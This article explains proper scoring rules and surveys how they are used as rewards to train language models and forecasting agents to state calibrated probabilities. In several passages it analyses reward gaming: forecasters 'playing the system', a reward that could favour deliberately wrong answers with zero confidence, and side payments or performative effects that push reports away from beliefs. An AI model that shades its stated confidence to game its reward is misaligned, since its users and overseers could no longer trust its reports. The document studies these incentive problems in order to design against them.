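# Proper scoring rules as training rewards for agents that report probabilities

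## What a proper scoring rule is and what it takes for granted

A scoring rule is a formula that scores a stated probability once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if a forecaster maximizes her expected score by stating the probability she actually believes. Meteorologists, economists and psychologists have used scoring rules since the middle of the twentieth century to compare forecasters and to pay them. Researchers have recently begun using them as rewards for training language models. The model states how likely its answer is to be right, or how likely some event is, and training makes high-scoring statements more frequent.

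A forecaster believes the chance of rain tomorrow is 70% and must report a probability, p. Under the Brier score, she receives −(1 − p)² if it rains and −p² if it stays dry, so scores range from −1 (worst) to 0 (best). A report of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 × (−0.09) + 0.3 × (−0.49) = −0.21, while reports of 0.5 and 0.9 both have an expected score of −0.25. Under the log score, she receives the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome. Her honest report then has an expected score of −0.611, compared with −0.693 for 0.5 and −0.765 for 0.9. The honest report has the highest expected score under both rules. Relative to it, the two misreports lose the same amount under the Brier score, but under the log score the overconfident report of 0.9 loses nearly twice as much as the underconfident report of 0.5.

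A simpler formula would pay her the probability she gave to what happened. Her expected pay would then be 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1, so she would claim to be certain of rain. The table compares this linear score with the Brier and log scores and with the spherical score, a third proper rule.

| Report | Brier | Log | Spherical | Linear (improper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
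| 0.5 | −0.250 | −0.693 | 0.707 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.210 | −0.611 | 0.762 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | −0.250 | −0.765 | 0.729 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | −0.300 | −∞ | 0.700 | 0.70 |

The concern that forecasters will tailor their statements to the scoring predates the theory of proper scoring rules. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, warned that weather forecasters may state something other than what they expect, because working out how a forecast will affect the verification score is often easier than analysing the weather. He called this "hedging" or "playing the system", and he proposed his score as one that would give forecasters no reason to do it.

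### Definitions

Write S(p, 1) for the score of a report p when the event happens and S(p, 0) for its score when the event does not. If the event has probability q, the expected score is

S(p, q) = q·S(p, 1) + (1 − q)·S(p, 0).

The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q. It is strictly proper if equality holds only at p = q, so that reporting q is the only way to maximize the expected score. The distinction matters because some proper rules give no useful incentive. One example is a rule that always gives the same score. Another is the zero-one score, which is 1 if the outcome the forecaster called more likely happens and 0 otherwise. If the chance of rain is 70%, every report above 0.5 has an expected score of 0.7, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer 0.7 to 0.99.

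The three standard strictly proper rules for a yes/no event, all with higher meaning better, are:

- Brier: S(p, 1) = −(1 − p)² and S(p, 0) = −p².
- Log: S(p, 1) = ln p and S(p, 0) = ln(1 − p).
- Spherical: S(p, 1) = p/√(p² + (1 − p)²) and S(p, 0) = (1 − p)/√(p² + (1 − p)²).

Signs and scales vary between authors. Brier's version is a penalty that adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the size of the one here. Multiplying a rule by a positive constant or adding a constant doesn't change which report is best, but other adjustments can. Meteorologists often restate a score as a "skill score", which is the improvement over a reference forecast divided by the improvement that a perfect forecast would have made. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that skill scores are generally improper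 even when the underlying score is proper.

Here q can mean either the forecaster's belief or the true probability of the event. The forecaster computes her expected score using her own belief, so the inequality gives her a reason to report that belief. When a trainer averages scores over thousands of real outcomes, the average depends on how often things actually happen, so the same inequality favours the true probability, which is the chance of the event given the information the agent has. The definition refers to the agent's information because many of these events are already settled. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) observes that once a model has written its answer, the answer is either right or wrong, and any probability strictly between 0 and 1 reflects limits on what the model knows or can compute.

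### The convex curve behind every proper rule

Let G(q) = S(q, q) be the expected score of a truthful report. For a smooth rule, the function G determines everything else:

S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1 − p)·G′(p)
S(p, 0) = G(p) − p·G′(p)

Weight the first line by q and the second by 1 − q, add them, and the result is

S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)·(q − p).

The right-hand side is the equation of a line tangent to the curve G, drawn over the interval from 0 to 1. The line touches the curve at the report p, and its height at q is the expected score. If G is convex, meaning that it bends upward, it never falls below any of its tangents, so no report can have an expected score above G(q). The report p = q achieves exactly G(q), so the rule is proper. If G is strictly convex, no other report achieves that score.

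The converse also holds. If a rule is proper, then for each fixed report p, the expected score S(p, q) is a straight line in q. The truthful score G(q) is the highest of these lines at each q, and the maximum of a family of straight lines is convex. Proper rules therefore correspond to convex curves, and anyone who wants a new proper rule can start by drawing a convex curve.

For a learner that improves by small steps, the slope matters more than the location of the peak. Differentiate S(p, q) with respect to p. The first term gives G′(p), the second gives G″(p)(q − p) − G′(p), and the two copies of G′ cancel:

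∂S/∂p = G″(p)·(q − p).

The slope of the expected score is positive when the report is too low and negative when it is too high. Where G″ is positive, the slope is zero only when the report equals the true probability. For a given error in the report, a larger curvature G″ makes the slope steeper. The Brier score has G(q) = −q(1 − q), and its curvature is 2 everywhere. The log score has G(q) = q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q), and its curvature is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at even odds and about 101 at a probability of 1%. The spherical score's curvature is instead largest at even odds, about 2.83, and falls to 1 at probabilities of 0 and 1.

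The gap G(q) − S(p, q) is the expected score an agent loses by reporting p when it believes q. It equals (p − q)² under the Brier score and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, under the log score. For small errors under any smooth rule, the loss is roughly half the curvature of G times the squared error. A slightly wrong report therefore loses very little, which is reassuring if the aim is approximate honesty but less reassuring if something else also influences the report.

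Several people developed this result over more than half a century. Brier gave the quadratic score in 1950, although Border, in the lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design*, finds his argument for it hard to follow. The statistician I. J. Good established the log score in 1952. The computer scientist John McCarthy stated the link to convex functions in 1956, without proof. In a 1981 letter, McCarthy wrote that a colleague, Gleason, had found an error in that paper affecting the case of only two possible weather outcomes. McCarthy added that he had lost interest and never understood exactly what was at issue. Leonard Savage developed the representation in 1971 as part of a theory of subjective probability. According to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the complete characterization for general outcomes came only with the 2007 journal version of Gneiting and Raftery's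 paper. The two-outcome formulas above are the simplest case of their theorem.

### A score as a bundle of yes/no decisions

*A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) gives the most useful way to think about why someone would prefer one convex curve to another. It connects scores to the decisions that people make with forecasts.

A market trader can cover her stall at a cost of t, and rain on the uncovered stall would cost her 1. Covering is worth it when the probability of rain exceeds t. She trusts the forecast, so she covers the stall whenever the forecast probability of rain, p, is above t. If she leaves it uncovered and it rains, she is 1 − t worse off than if she had covered it. If she covers it and it stays dry, she has wasted t.

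Now imagine a crowd of traders with thresholds spread from 0 to 1, and let w(t) be the weight given to those at t. Charge the forecaster for all their regrets together:

S(p, 1) = S(1, 1) − ∫ₚ¹ (1 − t)·w(t) dt
S(p, 0) = S(0, 0) − ∫₀ᵖ t·w(t) dt

The traders who went wrong are those with thresholds above p if it rains and below p if it stays dry. Apart from technicalities about jumps, every proper rule has this form, and for a smooth rule the weight w is the curvature G″. (Gneiting and Raftery's 2005 text gives the weight as −G″, but the sign should be plus because G is convex in their theorem.) When it rains, a constant weight of 2 gives a score of −(1 − p)², which is the Brier score, and a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)) gives ln p, which is the log score. The rule is strictly proper when every interval of thresholds has some weight, since otherwise the forecaster could move her report across an empty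 interval without changing her score.

The forecaster who believes 0.7 but reports 0.9 misleads exactly the traders whose thresholds lie between those numbers. A trader with t = 0.8, for example, pays 0.8 for cover worth 0.7 to her on average. These losses add up to 0.04 with the Brier weight and 0.154 with the log weight, which are the gaps between the honest and overconfident rows of the table.

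Choosing a rule thus means choosing which decisions should count most. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives far more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which matter for decisions about rare disasters and near certainties. If an event has a probability of 1%, reporting 0.1% raises the expected Brier penalty by about 0.00008 and the expected log penalty by about 0.014. The Brier score therefore gives a model almost no training signal for telling a 1% danger from a 0.1% danger, even though it is strictly proper. The log score provides that signal, but its penalties are unbounded, which causes other problems in training.

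McCarthy had already tied the forecaster's pay to the user's decisions. In his 1956 problem, the weatherman can also run experiments at his own expense, and the client wants him to run the ones the client would have run in his place. McCarthy's solution, as he summarized it in his letter, was to sell the weatherman the business and add a fair side bet on the weather. In terms of Schervish's thresholds, a proper score similarly gives the forecaster a share in the results of decisions based on the forecast.

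### Calibration and informativeness

Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. A common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts the reports into bins and averages the gap between each bin's mean report and its observed frequency, weighting each bin by its share of the reports. Damani and colleagues use ten bins for their language models' confidences.

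A forecaster can easily be calibrated without being able to tell one day from another. In an example from Brier's paper, it rained on three of the ten days forecast. A forecaster who said 30% every day would be perfectly calibrated over that stretch, but would score 0.42 on Brier's penalty scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts, which did distinguish between days, scored 0.19.

The two qualities are easier to tell apart in a larger made-up example, where it rains on 60 of 200 days. Anna forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day. Ben forecasts 10% on 150 days, 15 of which are wet, and 90% on the other 50, 45 of which are wet. Carla sorts the days as Ben does but rounds his forecasts to 0% and 100%.

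| Forecaster | ECE | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (always 30%) | 0 | −0.21 | −0.611 |
| Ben (10% or 90%) | 0 | −0.09 | −0.325 |
| Carla (0% or 100%) | 0.10 | −0.10 | −∞ |

ECE ranks Anna and Ben equally and Carla last, although Carla's forecasts carry far more information than Anna's. The Brier score ranks Ben first, Carla close behind and Anna third, far behind both. The log score also ranks Ben first, but it gives Carla an infinite penalty because she gave rain zero probability on 15 days when it rained. A proper score measures calibration and informativeness together, in proportions that depend on its curvature. Gneiting and Raftery describe the aim of forecasting as making forecasts as sharp (concentrated on few outcomes) as calibration allows. A low ECE is evidence of calibration but not of sharpness, so a drop in a model's ECE after training doesn't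 show whether the model still tells its good answers from its bad ones.

### How a scored report trains a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution that its parameters determine. When a prompt asks the model to end with a confidence, it samples a report such as "0.7" in the same way. It might write "0.7" on half of its attempts at a question, "0.9" on a third and something else on the rest. These frequencies are the probabilities of making each report, which are different from the probability that the report states.

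Training with a policy gradient works on these frequencies. In outline:

1. The model writes several complete outputs for a question, each with a reasoning text, an answer and a confidence.
2. A program checks the answer, or the event resolves, and the scoring rule turns each confidence into a reward.
3. The program subtracts a baseline, typically the average reward of the outputs for that question.
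4. It changes the parameters so that outputs above the baseline become more probable and outputs below it less probable, in proportion to the difference.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, using GRPO, a method of this kind. Their reward is one point for a correct answer plus the Brier score of the stated confidence.

A small calculation shows how a proper score could work through such an update. Suppose that a model reports 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 equally often on a family of questions it does not distinguish, and that the event happens in 70% of them. When the event happens, the Brier scores are −0.25, −0.09 and −0.01. Their average, the baseline, is −0.117, so the differences from it are −0.133, +0.027 and +0.107, and the update favours 0.9 most. When the event does not happen, the scores are −0.25, −0.49 and −0.81, the differences are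 +0.267, +0.027 and −0.293, and the update favours 0.5 most. Neither outcome alone favours 0.7 most, but the differences averaged over both outcomes, weighted 70% and 30%, are −0.013, +0.027 and −0.013. The honest report of 0.7 therefore becomes more likely and the other two less likely. This holds for the plain update, but standard GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards within each group, which changes the weights in the average.

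Gradient descent on a loss is more direct than a policy gradient. Damani and colleagues also trained separate classifiers, networks that take a question and an answer and output the probability p that the answer is right. The training program can differentiate the score with respect to p. With p = 0.5 and the Brier score, a right answer gives a slope of +1 and a wrong one a slope of −1. If 70% of such answers are right, the average slope is +0.4, which is G″(p)(q − p) = 2 × 0.2, with q = 0.7. Each example gives a direction and size for the change in p, even toward values the network has never produced. The policy gradient doesn't differentiate the scoring rule. It uses only the relative scores of sampled texts, so it can't directly reinforce a report that the model never samples. It also can't distinguish an overstated probability that scores well by luck from a good report until the luck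 averages out over enough similar questions.

Language models are also trained directly on a proper score before anyone asks them to state a confidence. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that the cross-entropy loss used to train current large language models is the log score with its sign reversed. In that phase, the report is the model's whole distribution over the next token, and the gradient passes directly through it. A probability that the same model later writes in words is a different kind of report and is trained differently.

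### What the theorem assumes

The inequality S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) describes average scores. Using it to predict what someone will report requires several further assumptions, which are easy to overlook for a weather forecaster and harder to grant for a trained model. The most basic is that there is a belief for the report to match. Oesterheld and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume an AI model can be ascribed explicit beliefs. Without that assumption, "honest" has no clear meaning for a model, though "accurate" still does.

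The reporter must also maximize her expected score. Border describes this as risk neutrality, meaning that she cares about the average payoff and not its spread. A forecaster doesn't meet this condition if she needs to clear a cutoff to keep her job, or if she dreads a very bad score more than she values an equally large gain. For a language model, the corresponding condition is that the training procedure must push toward a higher average score and reach the maximum.

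The forecaster must be able to report any probability. The inequality compares reporting the true probability with reporting any other, so it assumes that she can report the true one. A model that only writes multiples of ten percent can't report most probabilities. A model whose parameters force it to give the same confidence to questions of different difficulty is also unable to report the true probability for each of them.

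Proper scoring rules assume that the forecaster cares only about her score. If the public blames her for missed storms but not for false alarms, she has a reason to report higher storm probabilities than she believes. Because small misreports lower her expected score very little, even a modest outside interest can move her reports some distance from her beliefs. Machine learning rewards often include such interests by design, since they usually reward the same model for its answer as well as its confidence.

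The forecaster must also have no influence on the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) traces an explicit statement of this condition to McCarthy's 1956 paper, where it applies to both the forecaster and the party who pays her. We can safely assume the condition holds for rain, but it is doubtful for a forecast of heavy traffic that drivers hear before they choose a route. If the forecast affects their choices, q depends on p, and the derivation of the slope, which held q fixed while p varied, is no longer valid.

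## The view that a proper score is enough

A trainer can check whether a model's answer was right, or wait to see whether an event happened, but nobody can look up how confident the model should have been. People who hold that a proper score is enough think the trainer doesn't need that number, because a proper score turns outcomes into a training signal for probabilities. They expect the model's reports to become accurate, given enough outcomes and a competent optimizer.

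The usual alternative is to construct the missing confidence label. A trainer might ask a model the same question ten times, find that seven answers agree, and train the model to state 70% confidence in that answer. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, object that the stated confidence can then be no better than the constructed labels. If a model has a firm misconception and gives the same wrong answer all ten times, the label is 100%. A proper score depends on whether the answer is right, so here it gives the highest reward to a confidence of zero.

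Each training example supplies only an outcome of 0 or 1, but with a proper score, reporting the true probability still gives the highest average reward over many similar questions. Bani-Harouni and colleagues state as a proposition that a policy that maximizes the expected log score is perfectly calibrated.

Most training for reasoning gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues point out that a lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so nothing in the training keeps it accurate. They cite several earlier findings that models become more overconfident under such rewards.

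### Training only the confidence

Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested this view in a setting that suits it well. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, answered trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The training program then froze the answer and asked for a confidence from 0 to 10 in a separate step. It used PPO, a policy-gradient method, and rewarded only the confidence, with a log score clipped to keep it finite. Because the answer was already fixed, the model couldn't raise its score by answering differently, so the setting met the condition that a forecaster has no influence on the event.

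The untrained model mostly stated a confidence of 8 or more out of 10 and was right 63% of the time, for an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.346. Training cut the ECE to 0.023 and left accuracy at 63%. That drop alone doesn't show that the model could tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because a model that always said 6 out of 10 would have had an ECE of about 0.03. The AUROC is better evidence. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and a constant confidence gives 0.5. Training raised it from 0.59 to 0.86, so the model had learned a good deal about which of its answers to trust.

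The same method improved four other models. The table compares it with a trained probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether the answer is right.

| Model | ECE, untrained | ECE, probe | ECE, log-score reward | AUROC, probe | AUROC, log-score reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.346 | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.015 | 0.026 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
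| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.533 | 0.019 | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.362 | 0.099 | 0.130 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.321 | 0.030 | 0.092 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The probe has the lower ECE for all five models, while the log-score reward gives the higher AUROC for four of them. For the smallest model, the remaining ECE of 0.148 is far from the perfect calibration in the proposition, which describes the best possible policy and doesn't guarantee that training finds it. The probe's success still supports half of the view, because a probe also learns from right-or-wrong outcomes, without anyone labelling the correct confidence. But it casts doubt on whether the trainer needs reinforcement learning on the model's own words to use those outcomes.

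One reason to train the model itself is that what it learns may carry over to new kinds of questions, but the results are mixed. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the model trained on trivia had an ECE of 0.115, compared with 0.448 for the untrained model and 0.210 for the probe. On CommonsenseQA, its ECE was 0.293, slightly worse than the untrained model's 0.282 but much better than the probe's 0.482. The AUROC rose to 0.66 on MedQA and 0.64 on CommonsenseQA, so the model kept some ability to rank its answers on unfamiliar questions, even though its calibration improved only on MedQA.

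### Training the answer and the confidence together

Damani and colleagues rewarded the model for both its answer and its confidence, instead of keeping the answer frozen. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons, answers, reflects on its uncertainty and states a confidence. The reward includes a point for correctness because a Brier reward alone could favour deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence.

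They trained one model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where an answer requires combining facts from two paragraphs. To create real uncertainty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They trained another model on 15,000 mathematics problems. The main comparison is with the same base model trained on correctness alone:

- On HotpotQA, ECE was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with correctness-only training. Accuracy was 62.1% and 63.0%.
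- On mathematics, ECE was 0.10 and 0.26, with accuracy of 72.7% and 72.9%.

Before training, the base model had a higher ECE (0.53 on HotpotQA and 0.39 on mathematics) than either trained model, but it was also much less accurate.

The correctness-only model's HotpotQA results are exactly those of a model that claims certainty about every answer. It was wrong on 37% of the questions, its ECE and average squared error were both 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.50. If a model with RLCR's accuracy had said 62% every time, its squared error would have been about 0.235, and RLCR reached 0.21. Most of the improvement from 0.37 to 0.21 therefore came from lowering the general level of confidence, and a smaller part from distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, for which RLCR's AUROC was 0.69.

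Damani and colleagues tested whether the improved calibration came from the reward or from the instruction to reflect on uncertainty. When they gave the correctness-only model the same instruction, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the reflection raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. The reward therefore had the larger effect, as the view predicts.

The evidence for this view is weakest outside the training data. On six datasets that the HotpotQA model hadn't trained on, RLCR's average ECE was 0.21, much better than the 0.46 of correctness-only training and the 0.40 of the base model, and its accuracy was a little higher too. But its stated confidence still differed from its actual accuracy by 21 percentage points on average, seven times the gap on HotpotQA. The model also gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. Damani and colleagues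 acknowledge both problems in their conclusion. The theorem only covers questions like those in training, so these results don't contradict it, but people will use these models on other questions.

Like the probe, a separate classifier is a serious competitor to RLCR. The best one had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA. On mathematics it matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR did better on unfamiliar datasets, and it needs only one large model, while the classifier approach needs two. However, these comparisons don't equalize the training effort. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu and colleagues (2026) call for a test that gives proper-score training and an external calibrator the same data, model and computing budget.

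In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extended RLCR by training Qwen3-8B to list three candidate answers with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. On a medical diagnosis task, where several diagnoses can be acceptable, the ECE of the top answer was 0.01, about the same as the 0.02 of single-answer RLCR.

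On a harder version of HotpotQA, with at least one necessary paragraph always missing, the top answer's ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for single-answer RLCR. Puri and colleagues found that the model strongly tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%. Fewer than 30% of the lists contained the right answer, so the total should usually have been far lower. The scoring rule would have given lower totals more reward, and the format allowed them, but the model didn't explore them enough during training to learn this.

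### Forecasting real events

The view has the most to offer in forecasting, because an election or a court ruling happens only once, and nobody can say afterwards whether the right forecast was 60% or 80%. With trivia questions, by contrast, a trainer has an answer key and can sample a model repeatedly to estimate how often it is right.

A proper score favors the true probability on average, but individual outcomes are noisy, so a trainer needs many of them. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and one agent reports 0.7 while another reports 0.6. Under the Brier score, the report of 0.7 does better by 0.07 if the event happens and worse by 0.13 if it doesn't. Its average advantage is only 0.01, while the advantage on a single event has a standard deviation of about 0.09. It takes roughly 340 similar events before the average advantage is twice its standard error.

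Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used about 110,000 training questions. They took 10,000 from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts on yes-or-no events, and had a language model generate 100,000 more from news and similar sources. A 14-billion-parameter model read each question with news headlines from before the forecast date, stated a probability and received the Brier score as its reward. It saw each question once, in chronological order, because repeated passes let it memorize the outcomes. All 1,265 test forecasts were dated after the last training question had resolved.

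The results below are Brier penalties, so lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier penalty | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained 14B model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about two fifths of the gap between the model's initial score and the market's. The trained model also outperformed o1, a leading reasoning model at the time that was probably much larger. Part of the gain came from combining seven forecasts and from the extra generated questions. A single forecast from a model trained on the original 10,000 questions scored 0.199. Turtel and colleagues also had to alter the standard update and penalize gibberish to keep training stable. Someone who thinks a proper score is enough would consider these changes ordinary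 engineering fixes that don't affect the principle.

Later work has repeated the basic result with larger models. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a 2026 guest post by the forecasting company Mantic, describes training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The model's score on a forecasting tournament improved from 38.6 to 45.8, level with the best general models. A constant forecast of 18.8%, the rate at which similar questions had resolved "yes" in the previous tournament, scores 22.3. The method has since become routine enough to appear in software documentation, where Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* gives a recipe that needs only 1,024 training questions.

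The choice of questions still matters, because a proper score makes the true probability the best report for each question but doesn't make a badly written question useful for training. *Curating the Future* describes a project that, like Turtel and colleagues', generated forecasting questions from the news. Training directly on those questions made the model worse, but careful selection turned the same source into useful training data.

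### The information gap and the reporting gap

In Turtel and colleagues' experiment, the prompt included the headlines. *FutureWorld* (2026), which presents a system for training on a live stream of questions, notes that this setup gives the model no training in gathering information. A forecaster that makes perfect use of what it has read can still do badly if it read the wrong things.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, express this as a split of the total loss into two parts. Let q_all be the chance of the event given everything published by the forecast date, while q, as before, depends only on the information the agent has. Under the Brier score for a yes/no event, the average loss relative to an ideal forecaster who reports q_all is

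average of (q_all − p)² = average of (q_all − q)² + average of (q − p)².

The first term on the right is the information gap and the second is the reporting gap. The cross term disappears because q is the average of q_all over the situations that look the same to the agent. Ye and colleagues prove the general version for any strictly proper score, assuming the evidence contains no leaked outcomes.

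For example, a regulator must decide on a merger, and its staff have published a report. The chance of approval is 90% if the report is favourable and 50% if it is critical, and the two kinds of report are equally common. An agent that misses the report should say 70%, but suppose it says 80%. Its information gap is the average of (0.9 − 0.7)² and (0.5 − 0.7)², which is 0.04. Its reporting gap is (0.7 − 0.8)² = 0.01. Better calibration could remove only the reporting gap, because the agent has to find the report to remove the larger information gap.

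The name "reporting gap" could mislead because the gap covers everything between the evidence and the stated number. An agent that misunderstands an article has a reporting gap even if it sincerely states its conclusion.

AlphaBet trains an agent on both gaps at once. The agent, built on the open model GLM-4.5-Air, searches and reads news articles available on the forecast date, runs calculations and gives a probability for each possible outcome. Ye and colleagues trained it on 3,965 forecasting tasks drawn from 1,028 Polymarket events, most of them used on several dates. The reward was the Brier score plus a penalty for badly formatted output. They also dropped a normalization step from the standard update because it can shift the probabilities the agent learns to report.

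On Forecast-Dojo, a benchmark of 230 later events, the Brier penalty fell from 0.731 to 0.626, and the share of events where the agent's favourite outcome happened rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. On a second benchmark, FutureX, the penalty fell from 0.612 to 0.528. These figures use Brier's original scale, which adds the squared errors for all outcomes, so they aren't comparable with the 0.190 above. On Forecast-Dojo, the untrained agent was barely better than a uniform guess over the options, which scores 0.771. The trained agent matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 there (0.624) but was still well behind the crowd. Its average log score was 0.40 below the crowd's, compared with 0.73 below before training.

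Much of this improvement came from using each outcome several times. When Ye and colleagues trained on one date per event, the penalty was 0.668. The additional dates helped early forecasts most, with a gain of 0.072 for those made more than two weeks before an event resolved and 0.017 for those made in the last three days. This helps anyone who relies on outcomes alone, because resolved events are scarce and one outcome can properly score every forecast that preceded it.

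To find out which gap had narrowed, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the agent retrieved before and after training, then had different models forecast from each set without tools. The untrained model's penalty was 0.702 with the old articles and 0.686 with the new ones. The trained model's penalty with the new articles was 0.628. So about a fifth of the improvement came from better evidence and the rest from better use of it. The new articles also lowered the penalties of GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 0.011 and 0.012, so they were useful even to models that hadn't chosen them. This comparison measures how much each gap shrank, but it can't measure how much of the information gap remains, because nobody knows q_all.

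Part of the reporting gain was unrelated to reading. Without articles, the untrained model scored 0.801, worse than a uniform guess, and the trained model scored 0.765. The untrained model was probably giving some outcomes high probabilities without evidence, and training made it do this less.

A second agent from October 2026 shows how much the information gap can matter. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with a Brier reward and live web search on about 2,100 Polymarket questions. Its ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it scored better than four commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.5. But it beat Opus by only 0.254 to 0.256 on the yes/no scale, and always saying 50% would have beaten both with 0.25. The questions were hard by design, because Afifi and colleagues excluded those on which the market was already nearly certain, but the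 market price still scored 0.189. Giving the models that price improved their scores by 0.04 to 0.075, several times the largest training effect that Afifi and colleagues measured.

In principle, a proper score already rewards an agent for finding better evidence, because that raises its expected score. But the agent has to learn which searches help from the same noisy outcomes that teach it how to report. Afifi and colleagues' agent went from 3.8 searches per question to 2.25, which they interpret as discipline when results are empty or filtered. Ye and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster, an earlier method that supplies fixed articles during training. When that model had to do its own research on Forecast-Dojo, it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model, and its Brier penalty was 0.765, worse than the untrained model's 0.731. A defender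 of the view can fairly answer that OpenForecaster's reward never depended on searching, whereas AlphaBet's did, and AlphaBet found better articles.

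## The view that training and circumstances decide what is reported

People who doubt that a proper score is enough still accept the theorem, which identifies the best report for someone who maximizes her expected score and has nothing else at stake. But an actual agent responds to everything in its reward, and the result of training also depends on how the training program processes that reward before updating the parameters. The doubters argue that predicting a trained model's reports requires accounting for all these influences, of which the scoring rule is only one. Even a small influence can matter, because a report that is nearly right loses very little under a proper score.

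### Biased updates and outside stakes

Machine-learning researchers who hold this view ask whether the training update is unbiased, meaning that on average it points in the direction that raises the expected reward. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. They kept the log score as the reward and changed only the update. The expected calibration error was 0.29 with standard GRPO and 0.04 or less with three alternatives, a difference they traced to group normalization. They conclude that unbiasedness is a useful design principle for such updates. Ye and colleagues proved a related result for events with several possible outcomes, but they limit it to the local effect of the score on the report and don't claim that it determines whether the complete trained agent is calibrated.

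Mechanism designers, who study how to pay self-interested people so that they act as the payer wishes, ask what else the reporter stands to gain. McCarthy's 1956 condition that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event rules out one such gain. Boeken and colleagues say that most later work on scoring rules shares this assumption, and they prove that ordinary proper rules generally fail to elicit correct forecasts without it. Oesterheld and colleagues study the same problem with "oracle AI" in mind, a proposed kind of system that makes predictions but doesn't act on its own. They show that for any strictly proper rule, there are situations where exactly one report would turn out accurate but a different report has a higher expected score.

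McCarthy expected limits on what payments can achieve. In his 1981 letter, he conjectured that if a business depends entirely on one contractor, the owner can fully motivate the contractor only by selling him the business. He also expected theorems showing that if the result depends on the owner's actions too, in general no contract lets the two earn as much as they could if they were one person.

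An unbiased update with enough data would resolve the machine-learning researchers' concern but not the mechanism designers', because an agent that is better at maximizing its total reward is also better at exploiting any gain from misreporting.

### How far a side payment moves the report

A short calculation shows how large the effect of an outside stake can be. Suppose that an agent receives the score S plus a side payment h(p), which depends on its report but not on the outcome. The slope of its expected reward is the slope of the expected score plus the slope of the payment:

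G″(p)(q − p) + h′(p).

If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, the slope there is zero, so

p − q = h′(p)/G″(p).

The report differs from the agent's actual probability by the slope of the side payment h divided by the curvature of the scoring rule. If h curves upward sharply enough, the point where the expected total reward has zero slope can be the worst report instead of the best, but this can't happen when h is linear. A payment that doesn't vary with the report has h′ = 0, so it doesn't distort the report. One example is the point that Damani and colleagues give for a correct answer, which doesn't depend on the report once the model has written its answer.

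Suppose the agent earns a bonus of 0.1p for sounding confident, so h′ = 0.1. Under the Brier score, whose curvature is 2, every interior report is 0.05 too high. Under the log score, whose curvature is 1/(p(1 − p)), the error is 0.1p(1 − p), which is 0.025 at a report of 0.5 and 0.009 at 0.9. The table gives the best report for several true probabilities. The last column shows the best report when the Brier score is multiplied by ten and the bonus stays the same.

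| True probability | Brier + bonus | Log + bonus | 10 × Brier + bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.150 | 0.110 | 0.105 |
| 0.50 | 0.550 | 0.525 | 0.505 |
| 0.70 | 0.750 | 0.720 | 0.705 |
| 0.90 | 0.950 | 0.908 | 0.905 |
| 0.99 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.995 |

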